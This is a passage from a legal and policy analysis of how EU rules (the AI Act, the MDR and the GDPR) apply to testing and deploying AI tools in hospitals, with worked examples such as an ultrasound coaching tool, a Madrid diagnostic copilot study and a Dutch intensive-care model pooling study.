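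Real-world testing of Section B products would depend more on the country, because under Article 60a member states may allow it only after they adopt a framework and notify the Commission.

| Condition | Article 60 | Article 60a |
|---|---|---|
| Where testing is possible | Every member state | Member states that adopt a framework |
| Testing plan | The authority approves it, sometimes by silence | Developer and authority agree on it |
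| Registration in the EU database | Required | Not on the list of required conditions |
| Time limit | Six months, plus up to six more | The same |
| Participants' consent | Required | Required |
| Reversible output | Required | Not on the list of required conditions |

The lack of a requirement that output be reversible is surprising. A framework must still ensure a high level of protection for health, so a country could add this requirement itself, and should do so for diagnostic software.

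Article 60a(6) is also hard to interpret. It requires tests to comply with the law governing the product, but adds that this law must not affect Article 60a "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". For medical devices, a country could conceivably use this wording to relax the MDR's protections for trial participants. That would be hard to reconcile with the duty to protect health, and legislators could prevent it by stating that Chapter VI of the MDR always applies.

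If devices moved to Section B, an ordinary clinical investigation in a country without a framework would probably proceed under the MDR alone. Article 60 would no longer apply to devices, so the hard question about it would not arise there.

### How far the proposal has got

The Commission presented the proposal on 16 December 2025. It resulted from an evaluation that found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks in the current rules, according to *Medical devices*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an advisory body of employers, workers and other groups, welcomed the proposal on 29 April by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions.

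The Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December 2026 to keep most of the Commission's text, with some changes, according to RAPS. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, warned the same day about exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks. This suggests that the committee kept some form of the move to Section B. Some of the association's members have a financial interest in independent checks because they are paid to do them as notified bodies.

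The full Parliament still has to adopt a position and agree on a text with the Council, which represents the national governments. Until then, medical devices stay in Section A.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A developer that wants guidance during testing can apply to an AI regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which an authority supervises the development and testing of new AI for a limited time. Article 57 requires every member state to have at least one sandbox, run alone or jointly with other countries, in operation by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline.

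The developer and the authority agree on a sandbox plan. If the project includes a test on patients, the sandbox plan includes the real-world testing plan, which avoids a separate approval process. Data protection authorities take part if the project uses personal data. A developer that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not face fines under the AI Act, but it remains liable if the test harms someone. When the sandbox project ends, the developer receives a report that it can use as evidence when it seeks certification.

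The EU's AI Office may also open a sandbox, but only for systems it supervises. Those generally exclude AI in medical devices, so hospitals will need a national scheme. The European Commission has proposed adding sandboxes to the MDR. These would matter after a move to Section B, because the AI Act's sandbox rules would then apply to devices only once device law contained the AI requirements.

Britain's regulator, the MHRA, started a similar scheme called the AI Airlock in 2024 and took five technologies into the pilot. They included a Philips program that drafts the summary of a radiology report and a Lenus Health tool that predicts risk in people with chronic lung disease. The companies and the regulator worked on problems that existing device rules handle poorly, such as how to detect invented statements in generated text, how much explanation a clinician needs, and how to notice when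 a model's performance falls after sale.

The British pilot produced lessons about evidence but did not approve any product, so companies still had to go through the normal route to market. The EU sandboxes offer more legal benefits, including protection from fines and a report that certifiers must take into account. Still, the British pilot covered only five technologies in about a year, which suggests modest expectations for the EU sandboxes. A hospital with a trial due to start soon should not delay it in the hope of a place. A sandbox is most useful for a tool that raises an unanswered question, such as how to test a language model whose supplier keeps updating it.

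### Is the research exclusion a loophole?

Liane Colonna, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, examined the draft act in *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023). She asks in her subtitle whether the exemption allows regulatory arbitrage, in which organisations could choose whichever label brings the fewest duties.

The act does not define scientific research, and universities, hospitals and companies often develop AI together. A company could provide the money and computing power for a university hospital to develop a model as research, then take over the finished model. The act would not have protected the patients whose scans trained the model during its development. A hospital could also keep calling a tool "research" while its staff come to depend on it.

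Defenders of the exclusion can point to its limits. It only delays the company's duties, because the company must comply with the act before it sells the model. The exclusion for pre-market work does not cover real-world testing, where patients face the greatest risk. Article 2(8) also expressly requires research to follow other applicable laws. For a diagnostic tool, these include the MDR's rules on clinical investigations, national ethics review and the GDPR. Applying the full act to laboratory work would also make university teams write compliance files for models that mostly never leave the laboratory.

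These replies are convincing for diagnostic software, because the MDR covers the trial even if the AI Act does not. They are weaker for high-risk tools that are not medical devices. Some Annex III uses involve such tools, and a study of one might also escape ethics review if it involves no intervention on patients. A hospital could then run a long "research pilot" that affects people without any outside body examining the tool.

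The phrase "sole purpose" is the best protection against misuse of the research exemption, if authorities read it strictly. If anyone uses the output to make a decision about a real person, research is no longer the only purpose. An authority could apply that test by asking what staff do with the output, without judging whether the project is good science. A definition of scientific research would help less, since most of the doubtful projects would probably meet it.

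### The five versions of the ultrasound tool

Version 1 runs on stored scans, so Article 2(8) exempts it from the Act. If the researchers only want to study the images and don't plan to develop a tool, Article 2(6) may exempt it as well. Either way, the hospital should keep records of its training data in case it later seeks CE marking.

Version 2 is a borderline case because the software runs on live scans but nobody acts on its output. The hospital could argue that this silent test does not test the tool for its intended purpose, which is to inform clinicians. But the Medical Device Coordination Group treats a clinical investigation of a high-risk device as real-world testing. If the device authority classes the silent test as a clinical investigation, as Norway's probably would, the hospital should assume that Article 2(8) does not cover it.

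Version 3 is real-world testing, and neither exclusion applies. Whether Article 60 applies depends on the hospital's plans for the tool. If the hospital wants CE marking, the tool is being developed as a high-risk device, and a trial after August 2028 may need an Article 60 plan. If it intends to keep the tool under the in-house exemption, the guidance suggests that the tool is not high-risk under Article 6(1), so Article 60 would not apply. The hospital should record its intention before the trial starts, because that intention also determines the route under the MDR.

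If Version 4 is not a medical device, Article 6(1) does not make it high-risk. Article 2(6) could exclude it from the Act in a study where only the researchers see the scores. Once supervisors use the scores to judge trainees, research is no longer the sole purpose, and the hospital has to check whether this use is among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

Version 5 is in service, because the hospital has supplied the tool for its own use in ordinary care. The two research exclusions no longer apply, and any permission to test has ended. If the tool fails one of the conditions for in-house devices and so becomes high-risk, the grace period is unlikely to cover it, since only systems put into service lawfully qualify.

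## Tools that assess clinicians rather than patients

A program that scores a surgeon's technique, a trainee's scan or a doctor's conversation can fall outside the MDR, because teaching or appraising staff is not a medical purpose. It may still count as high-risk under the AI Act, whose Annex III lists uses of AI that can damage people's careers and rights as well as their health. The list includes uses in education and employment, and a teaching hospital both trains and employs clinicians.

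The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed reading of these categories. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article by the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, reports finding no formal timetable.

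The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) state that even the final text will not be binding. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) says authorities will probably use it as a benchmark anyway. The Annex III duties start in December 2027, so hospitals have about a year to decide how they will use tools that assess clinicians.

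### Coaching and grading

Point 3(b) of Annex III covers AI that evaluates learning outcomes in educational and vocational training institutions. The European Commission interprets "institution" broadly, to include universities, vocational training and continuing education. A medical school plainly qualifies, and a hospital that runs an accredited specialist training programme probably does too.

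The draft limits point 3(b) to summative assessment, which leads to a grade, a qualification or another decision about someone's path. It leaves out formative assessment, which only helps a person improve. One of its examples resembles an ultrasound coach. Software that listens to a language student and suggests better pronunciation is not high-risk if teachers don't use the output for grades. A learning assistant that gives similar advice is high-risk if the teacher also uses its reports to decide end-of-term grades.

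This distinction helps hospitals, but a court may not accept it. Point 3(b) expressly includes cases where the outcomes are used "to steer the learning process", which is what a good coach does for a trainee. The Commission argues that the Act targets decisions with a lasting effect on someone's education or career, a reading that fits the purpose of Annex III better than its wording.

Point 3(c) covers AI that assesses what level of education a person should receive, including whether a student is ready for the next stage. A score used to decide when a trainee may move from a mannequin to real patients could fall under this point even if it is not called a grade.

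### When the trainee is also an employee

Point 4(b) of Annex III covers three uses of AI at work:

- making decisions that affect the terms of employment, promotion or dismissal
- allocating tasks on the basis of a person's behaviour or traits
- monitoring and evaluating a person's performance and behaviour

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, systematically monitoring or evaluating workers is enough to make a tool high-risk, even if it has no effect on pay or working hours. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool may be high-risk if its output heavily influences how an employer evaluates workers, even when a manager makes the formal decision.

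Software that scores how surgeons handle their instruments in recorded operations evaluates performance if the head of department receives the scores. If the department also uses the scores to decide who does the difficult operations, the software helps allocate tasks, and the Commission points out that complex assignments can lead to advancement. A rota program that only checks whether a surgeon holds the required certificate would be outside point 4(b).

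The draft excludes from point 4(b) tools that support workers in their tasks without pressing them to produce more, provided only the worker sees the warnings. It also excludes voluntary training software that gives feedback only to the employee. Point 4(b) does cover training software if its assessments influence appraisals, promotion or job security.

The draft's rules for education and employment are hard to apply together to junior doctors, whose supervisors are often both teacher and manager. In education, the Commission accepts software that gives teachers insights into students' progress, as long as it does not help determine a grade. At work, showing the same information to anyone else in the organisation can make the tool high-risk. It is safer to assume that the employment rule applies, because a supervisor can't easily forget a poor score when writing a reference.

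Hospitals can also argue that their tools fall under the draft's exclusion for systems that employers use "purely and exclusively for medical and safety reasons". An alarm that alerts the operating team to a missing swab fits that description, even though it reveals a mistake. The argument is harder to make for a surgeon's monthly skill score. The score may improve safety, but if the department also uses it in appraisals, safety is no longer the only reason for using it.

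A hospital can also turn a low-risk product into a high-risk one. If it buys coaching software and uses the scores to choose whom to promote, Article 25 of the AI Act can make the hospital the provider, with the provider's duties, even if the supplier's brochure says the software is only for private coaching.

### Four exceptions, and why a skill score rarely qualifies

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if the system does one of four limited jobs. The European Commission says that providers must interpret them narrowly. Its examples translate to a hospital roughly as follows:

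| Exception | A hospital tool that might qualify |
|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorts recorded examinations by type of procedure |
| Improving completed human work | Corrects the language of a finished appraisal |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Flags marks that differ from earlier marking, for a person to review |
| Preparatory task | Puts attendance records into a report without judging anyone |

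None of these tools scores a clinician. Under the draft, scoring or ranking data goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and a specific evaluation of a case is more than preparation.

None of the four exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, including their performance at work. A program that rates a named doctor's technique fits this definition almost exactly. Even the marking checker would lose its exception if it assessed the examiners' personal characteristics to explain why their marks differ.

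A tool that Annex III covers cannot be exempted from high-risk status if it profiles people, but profiling alone does not make a tool high-risk. A private coach that profiles its user can therefore remain outside the high-risk rules if the Commission's reading of points 3 and 4 is correct.

Providers must document their reasons before relying on an exception, as SRD Rechtsanwälte emphasise. They also can't avoid the rules by splitting a product in two. If one module scores scans and another turns the scores into appraisals, the Commission would assess them as one system.

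### Rating a doctor's empathy

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer a person's emotions in the workplace or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A hospital cannot make a banned use lawful by adding safeguards. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

A tool that rates a doctor's empathy could be banned, high-risk or neither, depending on what it measures. If it analyses the doctor's voice and labels it impatient or cold, it infers an emotion from biometric data, which include voice and facial expression. Calling the result an "attitude score" does not change this, because the European Commission treats an "angry attitude" as an emotion. Showing the score only to the doctor probably does not change it either, because in the draft a smartwatch that tells its wearer about their own mood is still an emotion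 recognition system.

A second design uses a transcript to check whether the doctor asked about the patient's worries, explained the next step and left time for questions. The ban probably doesn't cover it, because it assesses what the doctor did rather than what she felt and uses no biometric data. If her manager receives the results, though, the tool evaluates her performance at work and is high-risk under point 4(b).

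A third design infers from the patient's voice whether the patient felt reassured, and uses the result to rate the doctor. The closest example in the draft is a call centre that analyses customers' voices, which the draft lists as high-risk rather than banned. By analogy, a hospital might lawfully use this design if it applies the safeguards required for high-risk systems. But if the software also analyses the doctor's speech for emotion, the ban applies.

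The medical exception would be too broad if it covered a tool because a more empathetic doctor may give better care, as the hospital might argue. Nearly everything hospital staff do affects patients, so the ban would no longer apply anywhere in the sector. Recital 44 of the Act gives therapeutic use as its example, which suggests a tool that treats someone, and rating an employee's manner is a different purpose.

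Pain and fatigue count as physical states, not emotions, so the ban does not cover a tool that warns a surgeon who is nodding off. The tool could still be high-risk if the hospital used the fatigue data to judge the surgeon's performance.

### Informing staff and their representatives

Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires a hospital to inform affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace. Under Article 26(11), the hospital must also tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. A public hospital that uses such a system to score staff must also carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27.

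These duties require employers to give information but not to obtain agreement. National law can require more, because Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows rules that protect workers better. In Germany, section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives works councils a right of co-determination over technical equipment that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply it to equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. German public hospitals generally have staff councils instead, under separate laws. Dutch works councils also have a right of consent over monitoring systems.

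National labour law can therefore apply to a tool that the AI Act does not class as high-risk. A private ultrasound coaching tool may not be high-risk, but if it stores every trainee's scores on a hospital server, a German works council could reasonably insist on rules about who may open the files. The hospital should raise this with the council before it buys or builds the software, while it can still change what the software stores.

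### Can a junior doctor freely consent?

A works council's agreement does not replace a participant's consent to research. That consent may not be freely given when a superior runs the study, because the superior may also write references, approve training and decide who gets to operate. A junior doctor may feel that refusing would be unwise even if nobody makes a threat. The European Commission gives workers' unequal bargaining position as a reason for regulating AI at work strictly, and the same inequality exists when an employer asks them to join a study.

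Doctors understand research better than most patients do, and a study of their scanning technique usually carries no physical risk. A rule that employees can never consent to research would make it almost impossible to test whether training tools work.

Clinicians can consent freely enough if their superior has no way to reward or punish them for their answer. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, requires someone independent to seek consent when a potential participant depends on the researcher. This could be a research nurse from another department. The superior should never learn who refused or see individual scores, and those who refuse should get equivalent training. In a department with five trainees, the superior will probably notice who is missing, so recruiting at another hospital is better.

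Ethics committees will sometimes miss the problem because some national laws focus on what a study does to patients. In CONFIDENT-B, for example, the pathologists were the subjects, but the trial was exempt from Dutch review mainly because its patients underwent no procedures.

### The Madrid simulation

Research can assess clinicians even when the tool assesses patients. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a program that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. The patients were computer simulations that spoke with the doctors, so the doctors were the only people whose performance the study measured.

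Thirteen family doctors from Madrid's public health service each saw 20 simulated patients in April and May 2025. The researchers chose 40 difficult cases. For each consultation, a computer decided at random whether the doctor would see the AI's suggestions. The doctors could not use reference works or other outside help in either group. They submitted up to three diagnoses at the end of each consultation, and three other family doctors judged the answers without knowing which consultations had involved AI.

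| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among those submitted | 105 of 140 (75%) | 78 of 120 (65%) |
| First diagnosis correct | 79 of 140 (56%) | 61 of 120 (51%) |
| First diagnosis matched the AI's wrong suggestion | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Average length of consultation | 364 seconds | 329 seconds |

After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the AI raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis on the list by 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The improvement in first diagnoses could be due to chance.

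The third row of the table shows whether doctors repeat the AI's mistakes. The program also produced suggestions for the group without AI, but kept them hidden. Doctors in that group still gave the same wrong answer as the program in 40% of the cases where it was wrong, presumably because the cases misled both. Without this comparison, all of the AI group's 57% would have looked like overreliance. The adjusted difference was 17 points, but the interval ran from 2.7 points in favour of the AI group to 36.8 points against it. The study was too small to establish overreliance or rule it out.

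The AI seemed to help most with the hardest cases, where the gain was 43.9 points. In the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did 7.7 points worse with it. The researchers defined difficulty by how badly doctors without AI had performed, which can exaggerate this kind of contrast. They present the result only as a hypothesis.

The 12-point gain is probably larger than it would be in a clinic, because family doctors normally have guidelines, colleagues and the internet, and most of their cases are easier than these. The paper's affiliations also include Medsys AI, which makes the tool, but the team published the data and analysis code, so others can check the calculations.

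### An ethics decision after the study

Cusacovich and colleagues state that their study did not need ethics approval under local rules because it involved no real patients, clinical care or identifiable patient data. The research ethics committee of La Paz University Hospital in Madrid confirmed this on 11 August 2026, almost 15 months after the last simulated consultation.

Even a late determination can settle whether the law required approval, at least in the committee's view, because the answer depends on what the researchers did. The written decision also gives a journal a document to check.

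It cannot replace a review. By August 2026, the committee could no longer improve the consent form, question how the team would store the doctors' results or ask what would happen to a doctor who performed badly. The committee also knew that the study had ended without reported problems, which makes any project look safer. If it had decided that approval was necessary, nobody could have obtained it in time.

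The determination also covers only ethics approval, not whether the program is a medical device or whether the study was a clinical investigation. The use of fictional patients suggests it was not a clinical investigation, but the study did measure how well the program supported diagnosis.

The doctors had some protection despite the late decision. They gave written consent, took part voluntarily and could stop. The consent material stated that the study would assess diagnostic accuracy. The researchers recruited through an online link and accepted at most one doctor per clinic, to keep participants from influencing one another. This probably also made it harder for colleagues to pressure them. The team could easily have asked the committee the same question before the first consultation.

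### Feedback during real scans

In the test of AI coaching at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, which the regional ethics committee exempted, medical students practised on volunteer patients. The Madrid study needed no approval because no real patients took part, but that reason would not have applied in Copenhagen. A team that wants to copy the Danish design therefore needs its own committee decision, because an exemption for a simulation would not cover the people being scanned.

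Under the Commission's draft, the Copenhagen coaching would be formative, and so not high-risk, as long as nobody used the results to grade the students. The small study could not show whether coaching improves trainees' performance after they switch it off. A trial to test this would have to score the trainees, which would produce data that a supervisor might want, so the protocol should state that the scores stay with the research team.

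### Version 4 of the ultrasound tool

Assuming that Version 4, the skill score for trainees, is not a medical device, its status under the AI Act depends on who receives the score and why:

| Use of the score | Medical student | Employed junior doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Only the trainee sees it | Not high-risk under the draft | Not high-risk under the draft |
| A supervisor sees it, for coaching only | Not high-risk under the draft | Probably high-risk |
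| It counts towards a grade, a certificate or promotion | High-risk | High-risk |

The exceptions in Article 6(3) do not change the last row, because the software evaluates a named person's performance and so profiles that person.

The hospital built Version 4, so it is both provider and deployer. If it chooses a high-risk use, it must meet both sets of duties once they apply. The MDR's exemption for in-house devices does not cover Annex III of the AI Act.

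The simplest way to keep Version 4 out of the high-risk category is to show each trainee their own score and give supervisors no access. The hospital should build that restriction into the software, since a written promise is easy to abandon when a supervisor wants to know who is ready to scan alone. If the hospital wants to use the score to help decide who is ready, it may, but it should plan for the high-risk duties from the start. It should not add a camera to detect whether a trainee is anxious or frustrated, because Article 5(1)(f) prohibits that.

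## Which data protection rules apply and what the authority decides

A data protection authority usually does not approve a study before it starts. Under the GDPR, the hospital must find a legal ground for using the data, assess the risks and be able to prove that it did both. The hospital has to consult the authority only if the risk remains high despite measures to reduce it. Some countries also require permission before researchers open patient records, but that permission often comes from an ethics committee or a health agency.

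The GDPR covers any tool that processes data about an identifiable person. A hospital must therefore follow it even if its software is neither a medical device nor a high-risk AI system.

### Grounds for using health data

A hospital needs a legal ground under Article 6 to process any personal data, and a second ground under Article 9 to process health data. Public hospitals usually rely on Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks in the public interest that EU or national law gives them. Private hospitals may be able to rely on their legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f), but public authorities cannot use that ground for their official tasks.

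In its *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, sets three conditions for relying on legitimate interest. The interest must be lawful and real, there must be no less intrusive method that works as well, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. Three exceptions matter most for feedback tools:

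- Article 9(2)(h) covers diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services, by people bound by professional secrecy.
- Article 9(2)(i) covers public health, including high standards of quality and safety for healthcare and medical devices.
- Article 9(2)(j) covers scientific research with the safeguards in Article 89.

The research exception applies only if it has a basis in EU or national law, and the hospital must be able to show that this law covers its project. If no such law exists, the hospital can ask patients for explicit consent to the use of their data, which is separate from their consent to take part in a study.

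The right exception depends on what the hospital is doing with the data. For a program that reads chest X-rays, the answers might look like this:

| Use of the X-rays | Likely exception | What the hospital must check |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing the patient | (h) | Whether the program is really part of care |
| Reviewing last year's errors to improve the service | (h) or (i) | Who may open the records under national law |
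| Measuring accuracy for a scientific paper | (j) | Which national research provision applies |
| Training a new version | Depends on why the hospital is training it | Whether the aim is research, a better local service or a product for sale |

### Royal Free and DeepMind: testing is not care

In a British case from 2017, a hospital trust chose the wrong row of that table. The Royal Free, an NHS trust in London, had given Google's AI company DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that alerts clinicians to acute kidney injury. The trust treated the transfer as direct care, for which British hospitals can assume that patients agree.

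The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority, rejected this for the testing phase. The trust was testing whether the app worked safely, and patients would not have expected the trust to use their records that way. The authority was also not convinced that a test needed so many records. It required the trust to establish a proper legal basis, complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an audit. It did not fine the trust or order it to stop using the app.

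Streams used a fixed NHS formula, not machine learning, so the outcome depended on the purpose of the transfer rather than the technology. The authority applied pre-GDPR law, and its decision does not bind EU authorities. But its reasoning applies easily to a hospital that runs a new model on its whole archive and classifies this as care.

One fair objection is that no responsible hospital would use software on patients without testing it first. A short check of an installed product on a small number of current patients arguably counts as management of a health service under Article 9(2)(h). That exception becomes harder to rely on as the check uses more records and has less to do with the care of those particular patients.

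### When building a model counts as research

The GDPR gives research several advantages, so hospitals have a reason to describe AI development as research. One of its recitals supports this description by counting "technological development and demonstration" as research. The EDPB accepts this broad reading but requires the work to be genuinely scientific. Its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) propose six factors. A project that meets all six would be presumed to be research. For any other project, the hospital would have to justify calling it research.

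A hospital that retrains an X-ray tool on its own images, for its own use, would get a mixed result:

| Factor | Retraining for local use |
|---|---|
| Methodical, systematic work | Met if the team follows a written plan |
| Ethical standards of the field | Depends on whether the team follows them |
| Verifiable results that the team shares | Not met if the results stay in the department |
| Independent and qualified researchers | Depends on who does the work and who controls it |
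| Aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing | Doubtful, because the aim is local |
| Potential to add knowledge or apply it in a new way | Doubtful for routine retraining |

The hospital would do better to look for a legal basis in the rules on quality and management of care. The same team would have a much stronger claim to be doing research if it compared several training methods, submitted the plan to an ethics committee and published the results. Under the draft, a commercial interest does not prevent a project from counting as research.

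The EDPB also wants "scientific research" to have one meaning across the EU. A project that counts as quality improvement under Danish or Norwegian ethics rules could therefore still be research under the GDPR. The hospital has to decide separately whether the project is research under each set of rules.

One advantage of research is that a hospital can reuse data more easily. Normally, a hospital must check whether a new purpose is compatible with the one it collected the data for. Article 5(1)(b) presumes that research is compatible, so a hospital can study X-rays taken for diagnosis without this check. It still needs a ground under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9 that fits research.

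The presumption does not apply in reverse. A hospital that collects data for a study has to do the compatibility check before using them for something else, such as building a product. It also cannot store scans indefinitely for unspecified "future research". According to the draft, it needs at least a defined area of research and a reasonable idea of how it will use the data, though not a complete plan.

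### The impact assessment and Article 36

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The regulation lists large-scale use of health data as an example, so most projects that train or test a model on hospital records will need one. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and set out the measures against them. The data protection officer advises on it.

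The EDPB tells researchers to look beyond privacy risks like leaked records to other rights and to consequences such as discrimination or stigma, including for patients' relatives. The hospital's plan for unexpected findings should also respect the wishes of people who don't want to know about an illness. For a diagnostic tool, a sensible assessment would cover wrong outputs and who they are likely to harm.

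Suppose a hospital wants a language model on a supplier's server to summarise psychiatric notes. In the first plan, the supplier receives full notes with names and keeps them for a month. The assessment finds a high risk. The hospital then removes names, shortens the notes to what the model needs and gets a contract that forbids storage. If the remaining risk is no longer high, the hospital can start the project without contacting the authority.

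If the supplier insists on keeping the notes and the hospital still wants to go ahead, the hospital must first consult the authority under Article 36. The authority has eight weeks to respond, plus six more for a complex case, and can suspend the deadline while it waits for information. Under the GDPR, a lack of response does not count as approval. If the authority believes the plan would break the GDPR, it gives written advice and can use its other powers, including a ban.

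The weakness of this system is that the hospital rates its own remaining risk, so a team that writes "medium" never has to consult anyone outside. But the authority can demand the assessment later, and an optimistic rating without reasons would then do little to protect the hospital. Authorities can order an organisation to stop processing data or to erase it, and countries may allow them to fine public hospitals.

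### Safeguards under Article 89

Article 89 requires researchers to use no more identifying detail than they need. In the EDPB's reading, they should use anonymous data if that is enough for the study, coded data if it is not, and names or other direct identifiers only if strictly necessary. A study that follows patients over time will usually need codes, because someone has to connect a scan with a later diagnosis.

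Other safeguards depend on the risk and include independent review, a secure computing environment from which researchers cannot download records, and contracts that forbid attempts to identify patients. Patients keep their rights, with limits. A hospital can refuse to erase data if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and can sometimes reject an objection if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest. The hospital still has to consider the person's situation, such as whether a rare disease could make them recognisable even without a name.

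### When a vendor hosts the model

If a hospital sends a scan to a company's server and gets back an assessment, the hospital is normally the controller and the company is its processor, which means the company handles the data on the hospital's behalf. The two need a contract. The company can choose technical details such as its security software, but it must follow the hospital's instructions and may not use the scans for its own purposes.

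Vendors often want to keep the scans to improve their products. Under the EDPB guidelines on research, a processor that sets its own purpose breaks the GDPR and becomes a controller for that use. A hospital that lets the vendor train on its scans should therefore treat this as disclosing them to another controller. Both sides then need legal grounds, which are hard to find if the vendor is improving a commercial product without doing research. For most purchases, a contract that forbids training is simpler.

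A company can also be a controller without seeing patients' names. The sponsor of a clinical trial usually receives coded data, but it counts as a controller because it decides in the protocol what data the hospitals collect and why. If a hospital and a company write the protocol together, they are probably joint controllers, even if only one of them handles the data. A company does not become a controller just by paying for the research or commenting on a draft protocol.

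In the planned Danish silent trial of fetal weight estimation, the Technical University of Denmark would be a processor if it only ran the analysis that the hospitals ordered. If its researchers helped decide what to study and which data to collect, it would probably be a joint controller.

### Coded data after EDPS v SRB

Hospitals usually replace names with codes before they share records. This is pseudonymisation if the hospital keeps the key to the codes separately and protects it. The data remain personal for the hospital because it can use the key. It was unclear whether the data are also personal for the recipient until the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a dispute about a failed Spanish bank.

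The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in coded form. Some of those who had commented complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, and the SRB challenged that decision in court.

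According to the press release on the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), coded data may be anonymous, and so not personal data, for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. But the SRB still had to tell commenters who would receive their comments. That duty arises when an organisation collects the data, so the court judged it from the SRB's position, not Deloitte's.

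The ruling concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which closely resembles the GDPR. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a draft, apply the ruling to the GDPR. In one example, a hospital sends coded extracts from patient records to an independent institute, which chooses its own research and never returns the data. Whether the extracts are personal data for the institute depends on the institute's means of identifying patients.

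A vendor that hosts a model for a hospital cannot use the same argument. Under the draft, a processor must assess the data from the controller's perspective, so if the hospital can identify the patients, the data are personal for the vendor too. Otherwise, a hospital could escape the GDPR by outsourcing. A vendor may therefore still need a processing contract even if it receives only codes.

This gives recipients a reason to present themselves as independent. The draft limits the benefit by requiring even an independent recipient to show that it cannot realistically identify anyone, alone or with help from others. The EDPB proposes testing whether someone could isolate one person's record, link it to other information or infer something about that person. The data are safely anonymous if all three attempts fail, but need further analysis if any succeeds. Detailed individual records, such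 as complete patient histories that hospitals may want to share, are generally easier to re-identify than totals and averages.

Anonymity can also conflict with patient safety. If a model finds a tumour that the radiologist missed, the hospital can warn the patient only if somebody still has the key that links the data to the patient.

### Pooling records: the Dutch intensive care study

Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, had a scientific reason to combine patient records. Three Dutch hospitals were already using Pacmed Critical, software that estimates a patient's risk of returning to intensive care or dying within seven days of leaving it. Each hospital had its own model because such models often perform worse at other hospitals. The researchers wanted to know whether a model trained at two hospitals would work better at a third.

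The researchers had data on 44,837 patients, some from as early as 2004. They trained the pooled model on patients from OLVG in Amsterdam (19,417) and Maasstad in Rotterdam (10,092), and tested it on 15,328 patients from Amsterdam UMC. They measured performance by how often a model assigned a higher risk to a patient who returned or died than to one who did neither, where 50% is no better than chance.

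| Model tested at Amsterdam UMC | Score |
|---|---|
| Amsterdam UMC's own | 76.5% |
| Maasstad's | 69.7% |
| OLVG's | 70.5% |
| OLVG and Maasstad pooled | 71.1% |

Pooling improved on OLVG's model by only 0.6 points, which is less than the variation between test runs. The pooled model also overestimated the risk for heart surgery patients at Amsterdam UMC, predicting 6.8% on average when the actual rate was 2.2%. A hospital would have to recalibrate it before use.

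Amsterdam UMC's ethics committee and a research office for the Santeon hospital group decided that the study was outside the Dutch research act and waived informed consent. Neither decision supplies a ground under the GDPR, and the paper's methods section does not name one. Article 24 of the Dutch act implementing the GDPR is a plausible candidate. It allows research on health data without consent if the research serves the public interest, asking for consent is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and the researchers protect privacy. Disproportionate effort would be easy to show because the study covers so many patients over almost two decades.

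Dam and colleagues write that they applied both "pseudonymization and anonymization", which have different legal consequences. The models used 52 variables per patient, and the records linked each stay to later readmission or death. A careful hospital would treat such a dataset as pseudonymised unless a proper test showed it was anonymous. The EDPB's research draft warns against letting patients think their data are anonymous when they are only coded.

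The company's role also needs careful assessment. The hospitals had extracted the data while introducing the product, and the paper lists Pacmed as an affiliation. If the company helped decide the study's purpose and design, it would be hard to classify it as only a processor.

The modest result makes the next request to pool records harder to defend, though it does not make the original pooling unjustified, since nobody could have known the result in advance. A hospital that wants to combine raw records for a similar model should explain why it expects a larger benefit, or leave the records where they are and train the model at each hospital in turn.

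### Keeping the model in the hospital: the Freiburg study

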